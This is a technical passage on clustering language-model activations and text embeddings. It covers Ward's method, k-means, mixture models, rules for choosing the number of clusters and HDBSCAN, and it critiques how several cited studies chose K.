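In Ward's method, merging two single points a distance $d$ apart adds $d^2/2$ to the within-cluster sum of squares. Merging two clusters of 100 points each, with centroids the same distance apart, adds $50d^2$. Because merging large clusters adds so much, Ward's method also tends to produce groups of similar size. The success of bottom-up methods in the vocabulary study may therefore not carry over to Ward's method, since that study attributes the improvement to dropping assumptions about centres.

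Changing K only splits or joins branches of the resulting tree, so the clusters at K = 500 are unions of the clusters at K = 1,000. With k-means, changing K can move every border. A drawback of the tree is that an early merge is permanent, even if it looks like a mistake after later ones.

### Latent concepts in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues opened this line of work in 2022 by using Ward's method to divide BERT activations into 1,000 clusters. They chose K to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. These limits keep clusters at a convenient size for human readers, but they don't depend on whether there is a gap between any two clusters. To make the computation feasible, the researchers also cut about 5 million tokens to 210,000 by dropping function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which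 left a sample far from ordinary text.

The annotators' answers suggest that 1,000 clusters was one of several reasonable levels of detail. They judged that 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%) would each form a meaningful group with its sibling, the branch next to it in the tree. For example, American rock bands and British rock bands combine into rock bands. The annotators also needed only 174 different labels for 279 clusters, even though a cluster could have more than one label.

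The clusters only partly matched standard linguistic categories. A cluster counted as a match if at least 90% of its tokens shared a tag. By this measure, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 3.9% matched a category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones raised the share that matched a part of speech to 50%.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, used the same method to study what fine-tuning does to a model's activations. They set K to 600, again to balance many small clusters against a few large ones. In the original BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, close to 84% of the clusters in the best layer did. Fine-tuning on sentiment instead lowered the share to less than 5% in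 the final layers.

Durrani and colleagues also tried values of K from 200 to 1,000 on BERT and reported the same patterns across that range. This consistency makes their conclusion about fine-tuning more convincing, but it isn't a reason to prefer 600 over any other value, since almost any fine division of the space will group neighbouring nouns.

### LACOAT

LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution) uses such clusters to explain individual predictions. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) first cluster the token activations from a training set with Ward's method. For a new sentence, they find the tokens that contributed most to the prediction and use a classifier to match those tokens to clusters. A language model then describes what the new sentence has in common with the cluster's contents. They set K to 600 for part-of-speech tagging and toxicity,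 and to 400 for sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT, 87% of the part-of-speech clusters consisted almost entirely of words with one tag. But there were 600 clusters and only 44 tags, or about 14 clusters per tag. Purity is much easier to achieve with 600 clusters than with 44, and pure clusters can still split a single category into arbitrary pieces.

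The matching step gives limited evidence about the borders between clusters. In a test on a held-out tenth of the clustered tokens, the classifier put nearly all of them in the right cluster in BERT's lower layers. In the last layer it was right for 84% of tokens in the part-of-speech task and 68% in the sentiment task, and the right cluster was among its top five choices for 99% and 94% respectively. The 2024 study attributes the errors to the crowding of last-layer activations into a narrow part of the space. If many borders ran through dense regions, one would also expect the classifier to frequently confuse a few neighbouring clusters.

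LACOAT's strongest result comes from changing the model's activations. The researchers subtracted the centroid of the most relevant cluster from the last-layer activation that a fine-tuned RoBERTa uses for classification. Sentiment accuracy fell from 96.3% to 55.9%, and 44% of predictions changed. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.14%. On the sentence-inference task, subtracting the centroid changed only 8.8% of predictions, compared with 0.55% for the random vector.

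The centroids clearly contain information that the classifier uses, but comparing them with a random direction is a weak test of whether the clusters have real borders. In this model, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from positive sentences or almost entirely from negative ones. So the average of an arbitrary handful of positive sentences would probably have a similar effect, and two large clusters might work as well as 400. A better control would subtract the centroids of an arbitrary partition within each class.

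### From Ward's method to k-means

Ward's method needs the distances between all pairs of points, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of points. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani looked for less demanding substitutes in 2024. According to the LACOAT study, they found that k-means and the leaders algorithm were viable. Leaders uses a fixed distance threshold instead of K, so the analyst still chooses how fine the clusters are. The LACOAT study adds that both substitutes assume round clusters and may miss groups with irregular borders.

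Yu, Garg and colleagues compared k-means with the hierarchical clustering from LACOAT on activations from Qwen2.5-3B. K-means took about seven minutes for 500,000 tokens. The hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed at larger sizes.

On RoBERTa and Qwen, removing a k-means cluster's direction changed the model's confidence about as much as removing a LACOAT cluster's direction. On Llama-2, LACOAT's clusters had a clearly larger effect on all three datasets, for example 0.041 against 0.023 on film reviews. But clusters with larger effects were not always easier to interpret. On news articles with Llama-2, k-means clusters had the smallest effect of the three methods but the best average rank from language models that judged the clusters.

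The third method in that comparison, developed by Yu, Garg and colleagues, trains a small network to compress each activation into one of K code vectors and then reconstruct it. When a code vector goes unused for a set period, the procedure moves it to an activation that the current codes fit badly. This keeps more of the available codes in use, so the number in use cannot serve as an estimate of the number of groups.

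Analysts also use k-means to sort large collections of text. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models, uses a language model to summarise conversations, then runs k-means on embeddings of the summaries. The analysts must choose K, and a larger K gives narrower topics. Because Clio clusters embeddings of summaries rather than Claude's activations, the groups are not evidence about categories inside Claude.

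### Mixture models

A Gaussian mixture treats the data as a sample from K overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of points that come from component $k$, and the covariance $C_k$ describes the cloud's width and direction. Each point gets a probability of belonging to each component instead of a single assignment. If all the clouds are round and equally wide, the model approaches k-means as their width shrinks to zero. If the covariances differ, the borders can curve and need not lie midway between the centres. In the earlier example of a wide group and a tight one, a mixture can give the tight group its own narrow component.

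The von Mises–Fisher mixture is a similar model for vectors of length one. Each component has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot x}$, where $\mu_k$ is its central direction and a larger $\kappa_k$ packs the points more tightly around it. If every component has the same weight and the same $\kappa$, and each point is assigned to its most likely component, the result is spherical k-means, which groups vectors by angle. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* tried spherical k-means to choose starting code vectors and then restored the average length of each group, because an activation's length can also carry information.

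Mixture models also return K components when the data has no clusters. A single Gaussian poorly fits points spread evenly on a line, so adding components improves the fit even though the line has no gaps. More generally, a mixture can use several components for one group that isn't bell-shaped. This may be why a mixture model gave the highest counts, up to 52, in the re-analysis of metaphors about time.

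### Mixtures of factor analysers

A full covariance is impractical for large activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each component would need about 8.4 million values for its covariance. A mixture of factor analysers describes each cloud with a centre and a few main directions instead. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. If an activation comes from component $k$, the model is

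$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Psi).$$

The columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary around the centre $\mu_k$, and $z$ gives the position along them. The last term is noise, with a separate variance for each coordinate. The covariance is then $C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, and the density of all the data is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(x\mid\mu_k,\;W_kW_k^\top+\Psi\right).$$

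With ten directions per component, $W_k$ has about 41,000 values for Llama.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with K set to about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 at two layers of each model. Each run used 100 million token activations, with starting centres from k-means on a sample of 4 million. The starting centres affected the result, and in a comparison of three ways to choose them, the average distance between the final centres ranged from 72 to 144.

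The components were either narrow, covering a specific token or pattern such as the word "National", or broad, covering a theme such as film genres. In Gemma, the share of narrow components grew with K, but in Llama most components stayed broad even at K = 32,000.

Many themes also spanned several components. Among 670 components from the mixtures with K = 8,000, a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. For instance, happiness and surprise had separate components within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. That neighbourhood could count as one cluster or as many, and the mixture does not determine which is right.

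The reconstruction errors contain some of the most useful evidence about what a large K does. The researchers replaced each activation with the mixture's approximation of it, or with its nearest k-means centroid, and measured the mean squared error:

| Model and layer | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 32,000 | Factor analysers, 1,000 | Factor analysers, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
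| Gemma, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

At every layer, 1,000 factor analysers did at least as well as 32,000 centroids, although they store only about a third as many vectors. Much of what k-means covers with extra centroids seems to be gradual variation within larger regions. The extra centroids reduce the error by cutting continuous stretches into shorter pieces, as they do with the evenly spread line, but in many dimensions.

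Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the components help locate information that the model uses. They changed selected parts of an activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. For these tests they trained smaller mixtures, with K between 25 and 250, and reported results for the best combination of settings. On Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% for the continent of a named entity, against 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2% for a leading method that uses labels. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixture scored 80.2%, the sparse autoencoder 64.9% and the method that uses labels 92.0%.

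A single factor analyser, which amounts to K = 1, matched the mixture's scores on facts about entities, so dividing the space into regions made no difference on that task. It scored only 35.0% on multiple-choice questions, so the division helped a great deal there. The centres alone were enough for facts about entities but scored only 39% on multiple choice, where the directions within each region also mattered. These results support using many local regions for some tasks, though a continuous curved surface would also be easier to describe in local pieces.

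The last experiment used the centres to steer the models' writing. The researchers moved an activation part of the way towards a centre, and a language model rated the resulting text for fluency and how well it matched the centre's theme. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although the advantage did not hold at Llama's layer 8. Prompting the model worked better still. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 components did not consistently improve the results, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra components may mostly split broad concepts into smaller ones.

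## How K is chosen, and why the usual scores cannot settle it

Analysts who don't want to set K by hand usually run a method over a range of values, score each result and keep the K with the best score. Most of these scores are internal indices, which use only the data and the clusters, without any known labels. The evenly spread line from the previous section is a good check on them because the right answer for it is one cluster. Here is what six common rules select:

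| Rule | What it looks for | Can it return K = 1? | Choice on the evenly spread line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | A bend in the curve of within-cluster spread | No | 3, 6 or 13, depending on the range tried |
| Silhouette | Points closer to their own cluster than to the next | No | 2 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | High spread between clusters relative to spread within them | No | The largest K tried |
| Gap statistic | Less spread within clusters than in random data | Yes | 1 |
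| BIC (for mixtures) | A good fit with few parameters | Yes | At least 2, given 1,000 points |
| Eigengap | A jump in the eigenvalues of a neighbour graph | Yes | The largest K tried |

### The elbow

The elbow rule plots the within-cluster spread (the k-means objective $J$ divided by the number of points) against K. The best achievable spread never rises as K grows, so analysts can't choose K by minimizing it. They look instead for the point where the curve stops falling steeply, because they expect separating two real groups to reduce the spread more than splitting one group does.

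On the evenly spread line, the spread falls as $1/K^2$. This curve has a clear bend although the data has no clusters, and the bend's position depends on the largest K plotted. One common definition of the elbow is the point farthest below the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. By that definition, the elbow is at K = 3 if the analyst tries values up to 10, at K = 6 for values up to 100, and at K = 13 for values up to 1,000. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line.

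In *Stop Using the Elbow Criterion for k-Means* (2023), Erich Schubert argues that the elbow rule lacks theoretical support and that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from it. He recommends older alternatives, including the Calinski–Harabasz index, BIC and the gap statistic. The line example supports his case against the elbow, but the alternatives also have problems.

Researchers still use the elbow method. In *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus*, Morse, Runfola and Ford (2026) ran k-means on embeddings of 12.7 billion Reddit comments, separately for each of 204 months. They first compared K = 30, 50, 70 and 90 and found that the spread at each K was very consistent over time, especially from 2009 on. That supports using the same K for every month, but it does not favour 50 over 30 or 90. To choose K, they tried values up to 220 on one month, April 2017, and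 saw diminishing returns after about 50.

A bend near 50 is weak evidence of about 50 topics, because the curve can have an elbow even when the data has no clusters. For points distributed evenly in a ten-dimensional cube, the spread within clusters falls roughly as $K^{-1/5}$, and the elbow of that curve is at about 33 when $K$ runs from 1 to 220. The choice of $K$ may matter little here, since Morse and colleagues wanted to track how topics move over time and later joined the monthly clusters into 1,005 groups. Repeating the drift analysis with 30 and 90 clusters would show whether its conclusions depend on $K$.

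### The silhouette

The silhouette compares two distances for each point. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from point $i$ to the other points in its cluster, and $b_i$ the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

The silhouette is near 1 for a point well inside its cluster, near 0 for a point on a border, and negative for a point that is closer to another cluster. Analysts average it over all points and pick the K with the highest average. At K = 1 there is no other cluster, so $b_i$ and the silhouette are undefined, and the rule can never return one cluster.

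A common guide counts an average above 0.5 as reasonable structure and above 0.7 as strong. Suppose k-means splits the evenly spread line at its midpoint. For a point at position $x$ in the left half, the average distances are

$$a(x)=x^2+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2,\qquad b(x)=\tfrac34-x.$$

The right half mirrors the left, so the mean silhouette is

$$2\int_0^{1/2}\left(1-\frac{x^2+(\frac12-x)^2}{\frac34-x}\right)dx=2-\tfrac54\ln 3\approx 0.63.$$

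The line has no clusters, yet its mean score at K = 2 is well above the 0.5 threshold. The mean is 0.59 for three clusters, 0.57 for four and 0.54 for ten, and it stays above 0.51 for any number of clusters. Because the mean is highest at K = 2, the rule selects two clusters.

The score does rise when the data has a real gap. If we remove the middle fifth of the line, the silhouette at K = 2 goes from 0.63 to 0.77. To interpret a value, we need to know what the same kind of data would score without clusters.

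In many dimensions the thresholds fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting real clusters. The two Gaussian clouds from the section on preparation have a silhouette of about 0.7 in two dimensions but only about 0.01 in 1,000, because distances within and between the clouds become nearly equal. Even in 1,000 dimensions, assigning each point to the nearer true centre identifies its cloud in almost every case. Yet the silhouette of these two clusters is far below the 0.63 that data with no clusters can produce.

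### Ten narratives at a silhouette of 0.16

In *CART*, Semoglou, Tselentis and Pavlopoulos (2026) used silhouettes to choose K three times in one analysis of Greek parliamentary debates about the 2023 Tempi train crash, clustering text embeddings each time. They first clustered 117,716 paragraphs, trying K from 15 to 100, and selected K = 52. They then removed the quarter of paragraphs with the least certain cluster assignments and repeated the search, which gave K = 41.

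For these two searches, Semoglou and colleagues used a version of the silhouette that is faster to compute because it uses distances to centroids instead of average distances to points. For points spread evenly along the line, this version gives $1-\ln(4/3)\approx0.71$ at K = 2, which is high enough to count as strong structure. Removing uncertain points can also create the separation that the score measures. If we drop the quarter of the line nearest the midpoint, the ordinary silhouette rises from 0.63 to 0.79. Semoglou and colleagues used these clusters only to find relevant paragraphs, and they caution that the score is not evidence of what the paragraphs are about.

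A language model then turned the relevant paragraphs into 4,537 short statements. A method that averages silhouettes over repeated subsamples selected K = 10 for these statements, and the study used the ten clusters as its families of political narratives. The overall silhouette was about 0.16 with k-means and about 0.20 with a variant that gives more weight to points with high silhouettes. Because the variant is built around the silhouette, it would be expected to score higher, so the increase is little evidence that its cluster borders are more real.

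By the usual guide, an average silhouette of 0.16 is too low for even weak structure, but clear groups in high-dimensional embeddings could also score that low. The statements are more informative. Two of the families have the representative statements "Government cover-up obstructs Tempi crash accountability investigation" and "Government obstructs crash investigation to conceal accountability", and it is hard to see a natural border between them. The family about the opposition exploiting the tragedy, which had the highest average silhouette, is easier to tell apart from the rest. Ten may be a convenient number of families for a summary, with some borders much better supported than others.

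### Calinski–Harabasz and the gap statistic

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. Write $W_K$ for the total squared distance of points to their centroids, which is the k-means objective, and $B_K$ for the rest of the total squared distance to the overall mean. For $N$ points,

$$\mathrm{CH}(K)=\frac{B_K/(K-1)}{W_K/(N-K)}.$$

The analyst picks the K with the highest index value. Dividing by $K-1$ is meant to stop the index from automatically rewarding extra clusters. The index is undefined at K = 1 because both $B_K$ and $K-1$ are zero.

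On the evenly spread line, $B_K/W_K=K^2-1$, and the index simplifies to $(K+1)(N-K)$. The index grows until K reaches about half the number of points, so the rule selects the largest K the analyst tries. For points evenly spread in a ten-dimensional cube, it selects K = 2. Neither set of points contains clusters, and the selected values differ only because adding clusters reduces the spread within them faster in one dimension than in ten.

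Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the gap statistic in 2001 to compare the data with a case that has no clusters. The analyst draws random points evenly from a box that covers the data, clusters them in the same way, and computes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=\mathbb E^*[\log W_K]-\log W_K,$$

where $\mathbb E^*$ is the average over many such random datasets. The rule selects the smallest K for which $\mathrm{Gap}(K)\ge\mathrm{Gap}(K+1)-s_{K+1}$, with $s_{K+1}$ allowing for chance variation in the simulation. It can return K = 1.

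On the evenly spread line, the data and the random points have the same distribution, so the gap is about zero at every K and the rule returns one cluster, apart from sampling error. None of the other five rules gets this case right. With the middle fifth of the line removed, the gap is −0.22, 0.45 and 0.11 for one, two and three clusters, so the rule returns two.

But a box may be a poor model of data without clusters. For an unbroken ring of radius 1 inside a square, the gap is −0.41 at K = 1 and −0.36 at K = 2, so with enough points the rule rejects one cluster. The gap keeps growing with K because the spread falls roughly as $1/K^2$ for the ring and only as $1/K$ for the square. This growth reflects the ring's failure to fill the square, but is no evidence of separate groups. Language model activations may well lie on such curves, as in the earlier examples of months and years, so a box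 is a risky comparison for them.

### BIC and the eigengap

For mixture models, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log N.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture and $p$ is the number of free parameters. The chosen K is the one with the lowest value, and K = 1 is allowed.

BIC compares descriptions of the density, so it can select several components for a single group. A single Gaussian fits the evenly spread line poorly because it puts too much probability in the middle and some beyond the ends. With 1,000 points, going from one component to two raises $2\log L$ by roughly 145, while the penalty for the three extra parameters is only about 21, so the two-component model has the better BIC. The penalty for each component grows with $\log N$ and the improvement in fit grows with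 $N$, so a larger sample of the same line supports still more components. The re-analysis of metaphors about time also used BIC to choose its mixture sizes, which ranged from 20 to 52.

When the data have many dimensions, the penalty for extra parameters can dominate the score. Okcu and colleagues clustered 25,000 vectors of 100 numbers with k-means. In a Gaussian mixture fitted to data of that size, each extra component with a full covariance has 5,151 parameters and adds about 52,000 to the penalty. If the analyst allows only a separate variance for each coordinate, each extra component adds about 2,000. The choice of component shape can therefore affect K as much as the data do.

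The eigengap rule chooses K for spectral clustering, which works on a graph that links similar points. Let $A$ be the matrix of link weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each point's total link weight. The Laplacian matrix $L_G=D-A$ has eigenvalues $0=\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots$, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. If a few weak links join K dense groups, the first K eigenvalues are near zero and the next is much larger. The rule selects the K with the largest jump from $\lambda_K$ to $\lambda_{K+1}$, so it returns one cluster if the first jump is the largest.

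If we link each point on the line to its immediate neighbours, the early eigenvalues are proportional to 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The jumps between them are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the largest jump within any modest range is the last one, and the rule selects the largest K the analyst considers. The selected K also depends on how many neighbours each point is linked to. Using fewer neighbours tends to break the graph into more pieces, which raises K.

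### The square root of the number of steps

Some studies skip the scores and use a formula. *SARL*, which sets K to about the square root of the number of steps in a model's reasoning, does so inside a training method. It treats each cluster of step embeddings in an answer as a node and links two nodes whenever a step in one directly follows a step in the other. The model's reward depends only on this graph:

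$$\mathrm{SR}=\tfrac12\,C+\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

$C$ measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when every pair of nodes has a link.

K therefore affects how hard the reward is to earn. An answer of 100 steps has at most 99 transitions. With the square-root rule, it has 10 nodes and needs 45 links for the full reward. With 20 nodes, it would need 190 links, which is more than 99 transitions can provide. A model could receive a lower reward for the same reasoning just because the analyst used a larger K.

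The method raised the model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% from the same training algorithm with correct answers as the reward. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for training, but the reward could work even if the clusters are not distinct reasoning functions. It might mainly encourage varied steps and returns to earlier ideas, which many different groupings would detect.

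*SARL* uses the formula only for mathematics, where it reports that k-means was stable across runs. For open-ended tasks it switches to HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data but needs a minimum cluster size. *SARL* sets that minimum by a formula too, as a quarter of the number of steps, kept between 2 and 5.

### A small dictionary as a clustering method

Venhoff and colleagues chose the number of categories in a more elaborate way. For the averaged activation $x$ of a sentence, their sparse autoencoder computes

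$$z=\mathrm{Top}_3\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_3$ keeps the three largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, so the network must rebuild every sentence from at most three of them. If it could use only one entry at a fixed strength, this would be close to k-means.

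Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have far more dictionary entries than the activations have dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues used only 5 to 50 entries so that they would capture broad types of reasoning instead of small details of wording. They treat the dictionary size as the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect a model to use, so it serves as K. The method produces however many entries it is set to produce.

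They trained these autoencoders on nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 430,122 sentences written in response to 12,102 exam questions. For each model they tried ten sizes at six layers. Language models graded every resulting set of categories, and the final score was the average of three parts:

- Consistency: how well a grader can tell from a category's description which sentences belong to it.
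- Completeness: how well sentences fit the category they were assigned to.
- Independence: the share of category pairs that a grader judges to be sufficiently different.

The score tended to rise with the number of categories, and there are reasons to expect this whatever the data contain. Narrower categories can have more exact descriptions, which should help completeness. Independence can rise even when the categories are just as redundant. Suppose every category has exactly one near-duplicate. With 10 categories, 5 of the 45 pairs are duplicates and independence is 0.89. With 50 categories, 25 of the 1,225 pairs are duplicates and independence is 0.98.

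Choosing the highest score would have favoured large dictionaries, so the researchers looked for an elbow instead. They placed it at 10 to 20 categories overall and used between 5 and 15 for individual models. This method has the weaknesses of any elbow, plus two others. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each model, so the plot doesn't show whether the improvement from 5 to 50 categories was large or tiny. The graders' agreement with human annotators was also only moderate, at 0.45 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although it was much higher for well-defined categories.

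The finished categories suggest that dictionary size affects what counts as a separate mechanism. The 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning has both "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps" among its 15 categories. The related 32-billion-parameter model has "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Performing Calculations". The smallest model's ten categories include "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which looks more like an exam subject than a type of reasoning. A smaller dictionary might merge the calculation categories, and different questions might remove the legal one.

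Venhoff and colleagues tested stability by training a dictionary of 15 entries five times from different random starts. They paired entries between runs and counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as matches. On average 93.3% of the pairs matched, against about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. However, the researchers also report that entries within a single dictionary often had cosine similarities near 1. If that holds for the dictionary they tested, even two unrelated entries could pass the threshold, and the high match rate would be weaker evidence of stability. A natural check would be to compare the similarity of matched pairs with that of unmatched entries.

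The stability test also kept the size at 15, so agreement between random starts is no evidence for that size, as with k-means on the evenly spread line. A more relevant test would train dictionaries of size 10, 15 and 20 and check which categories appear in all three. A human annotator also labelled the 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels. Eight labels matched exactly and six partly, so most of the categories are recognisable, but a person could probably recognise many of them at other sizes too.

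Steering experiments give stronger evidence that the categories carry useful information. The researchers learned a steering vector for each category and used it to push a base model towards that type of reasoning. In two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. Steering towards a random category closed only 20% to 28%. The choice of category therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't test whether 8 or 30 categories would work as well. In one distilled model, two categories accounted for more than 99% of the steered positions on grade-school mathematics problems.

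### Choosing K by performance on a task

When clusters are a means to some other end, the analyst can try several values of K and keep the one that works best. Bhaumik, dos Santos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cluster Validation Indices as Self-Supervised Objectives for Text Representation Learning* to improve BERT's text embeddings. Their method, SILK, runs k-means on embeddings of about 18,800 newsgroup posts, adjusts BERT to move the average centroid-based silhouette towards 0.5, and repeats both steps. Finally, the researchers freeze BERT and train a linear classifier on its embeddings of other texts.

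They selected K by the classifier's accuracy on validation data:

| Test dataset | Classes | Best K | K per class | SILK accuracy | Best rival accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 (types of question) | 6 | 150 | 25 | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Snippets (web search results) | 8 | 120 | 15 | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| StackOverflow (technical questions) | 20 | 200 | 10 | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Bhaumik and colleagues say the best K is roughly ten times the number of classes, though the ratio is 25 for the first dataset. They explain that with too few clusters, unrelated topics share a centroid and training pulls them together. With too many, the nearest other centroid often belongs to the same topic, so training pushes apart texts that should stay close. Accuracy changed little around each peak, so K only needs to have the right order of magnitude.

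The best K was 150, 120 or 200 depending on the later test, even though the newsgroup posts were the same each time, so these values can't be counts of the categories in the posts. Bhaumik and colleagues similarly conclude that the clusters divide up the space and do not stand in for the labels. The silhouette can't confirm the clusters either, because training moves it towards a target.

A useful K can be large even when the data have no clusters at all. Suppose we want to predict a quantity that rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the evenly spread line, and each measurement of it has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. We cut the line into K segments and predict the average measurement within each one. The expected squared error is approximately

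$$\frac{1}{12K^2}+\frac{\sigma^2K}{N}.$$

The first term falls as the segments get shorter, and the second rises because each average uses fewer measurements. The best K is $(N/6\sigma^2)^{1/3}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is about 26 segments for 1,000 points and about 119 for 100,000. The best K therefore increases with the amount of data, even though the line has no natural boundaries.

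## How HDBSCAN finds clusters without being given K

Density-based methods don't require the analyst to choose K. HDBSCAN, a common choice for text, groups the points at every level of density and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of levels. The analyst still sets a minimum cluster size and a number of neighbours, and changing either can change how many clusters the method finds in the same data.

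### From density levels to DBSCAN

Hartigan's definition gives a different set of clusters at each density threshold $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the way these clusters split forms a tree. Each branch is a cluster and covers the range of $\lambda$ over which that cluster is a single separate piece. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) defines the task of a clustering algorithm as approximating this tree from a finite sample.

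DBSCAN, an older method, uses one level of the tree. The analyst chooses a radius $\varepsilon$ and a number of neighbours $k$. A point with at least $k$ neighbours within the radius is a core point. Two core points belong to the same cluster if they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other or are linked by a chain of core points, each within $\varepsilon$ of the next. Clusters also include border points, which lie within $\varepsilon$ of a core point but have too few neighbours to be core points. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains that HDBSCAN builds on DBSCAN\*, a stricter version that counts border points as noise.

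Take nine points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20. With $k=2$, not counting the point itself as a neighbour, DBSCAN\* gives these results:

| Radius | Clusters | Noise points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | All nine |
| 1.5 | {1, 2} and {11, 12} | 0, 3, 10, 13, 20 |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13} | 20 |
| 7.5 | One cluster of eight points | 20 |
| 9 | One cluster of nine points | None |

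The number of clusters depends on the radius, and sometimes no single radius separates all the groups correctly. Suppose two tight groups, each with neighboring points 0.1 apart, are 0.5 from each other, while a looser group elsewhere has neighboring points 1 apart. A radius below 0.5 keeps the tight groups separate but labels the loose group as noise. Any radius large enough to connect the loose group also merges the tight ones.

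### HDBSCAN step by step

HDBSCAN works with all radii at once. It first computes each point's core distance, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. With $k=2$, the core distance is 1 for points 1, 2, 11 and 12. It is 2 for points 0, 3, 10 and 13, which lie at the ends of their groups, and 8 for the isolated point 20.

The next step replaces the ordinary distance $d$ between two points with the mutual reachability distance:

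$$d_{\text{mreach}}(x,y)=\max\{d_{\text{core}}(x),\;d_{\text{core}}(y),\;d(x,y)\}.$$

The mutual reachability distance between two points is the smallest radius at which both are core points and lie within reach of each other. It moves points in sparse regions further away. For example, the points 13 and 20 are 7 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 8. This makes a thin trail of stray points between two groups less likely to join them, as is known to happen with methods that link points by ordinary distance alone.

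HDBSCAN then builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. In the example, links of length 1 join point 1 to point 2 and point 11 to point 12. Links of length 2 attach points 0, 3, 10 and 13, a link of length 7 joins the two groups, and a link of length 8 attaches point 20.

Removing the links from longest to shortest produces the hierarchy. HDBSCAN measures each level of the hierarchy by $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$, so a higher $\lambda$ means a denser region. The point at 20 separates at $\lambda=1/8$, the two groups separate at $1/7$, and both groups break up at $1/2$.

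Most splits in a large dataset only detach a point or two, so HDBSCAN condenses the tree with a minimum cluster size $m$. A split counts only if both parts have at least $m$ points. If one part is too small, the larger part continues as the same cluster and the smaller part's points drop out of it. With $m=3$, losing 20 does not count as a split, but separating the two groups does.

Each remaining cluster $C$ gets a stability score, which adds up how long its points stay in it:

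$$\sigma(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\bigl(\lambda_{\text{leave}}(x)-\lambda_{\text{birth}}(C)\bigr).$$

Both groups of four form at $\lambda=1/7$ and break up at $\lambda=1/2$, so each has a stability of $4(1/2-1/7)\approx1.43$. The cluster of all nine points loses one point at $\lambda=1/8$ and the other eight at $\lambda=1/7$, so its stability is $1/8+8/7\approx1.27$ if it starts at $\lambda=0$.

Finally, HDBSCAN selects the non-overlapping clusters with the largest total stability. The two groups have a total stability of 2.86, compared with 1.27 for the cluster containing both, so HDBSCAN selects the two groups. The point 20 dropped out before either group formed, so HDBSCAN labels it as noise. K-means with K = 2 would put it in the same cluster as 10, 11, 12 and 13.

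HDBSCAN selects clusters separately in each branch, so it can keep a loose group at a low density and two tight groups at a high one. The selection also doesn't depend on the scale of the distances, because multiplying every distance by ten divides every stability by ten.

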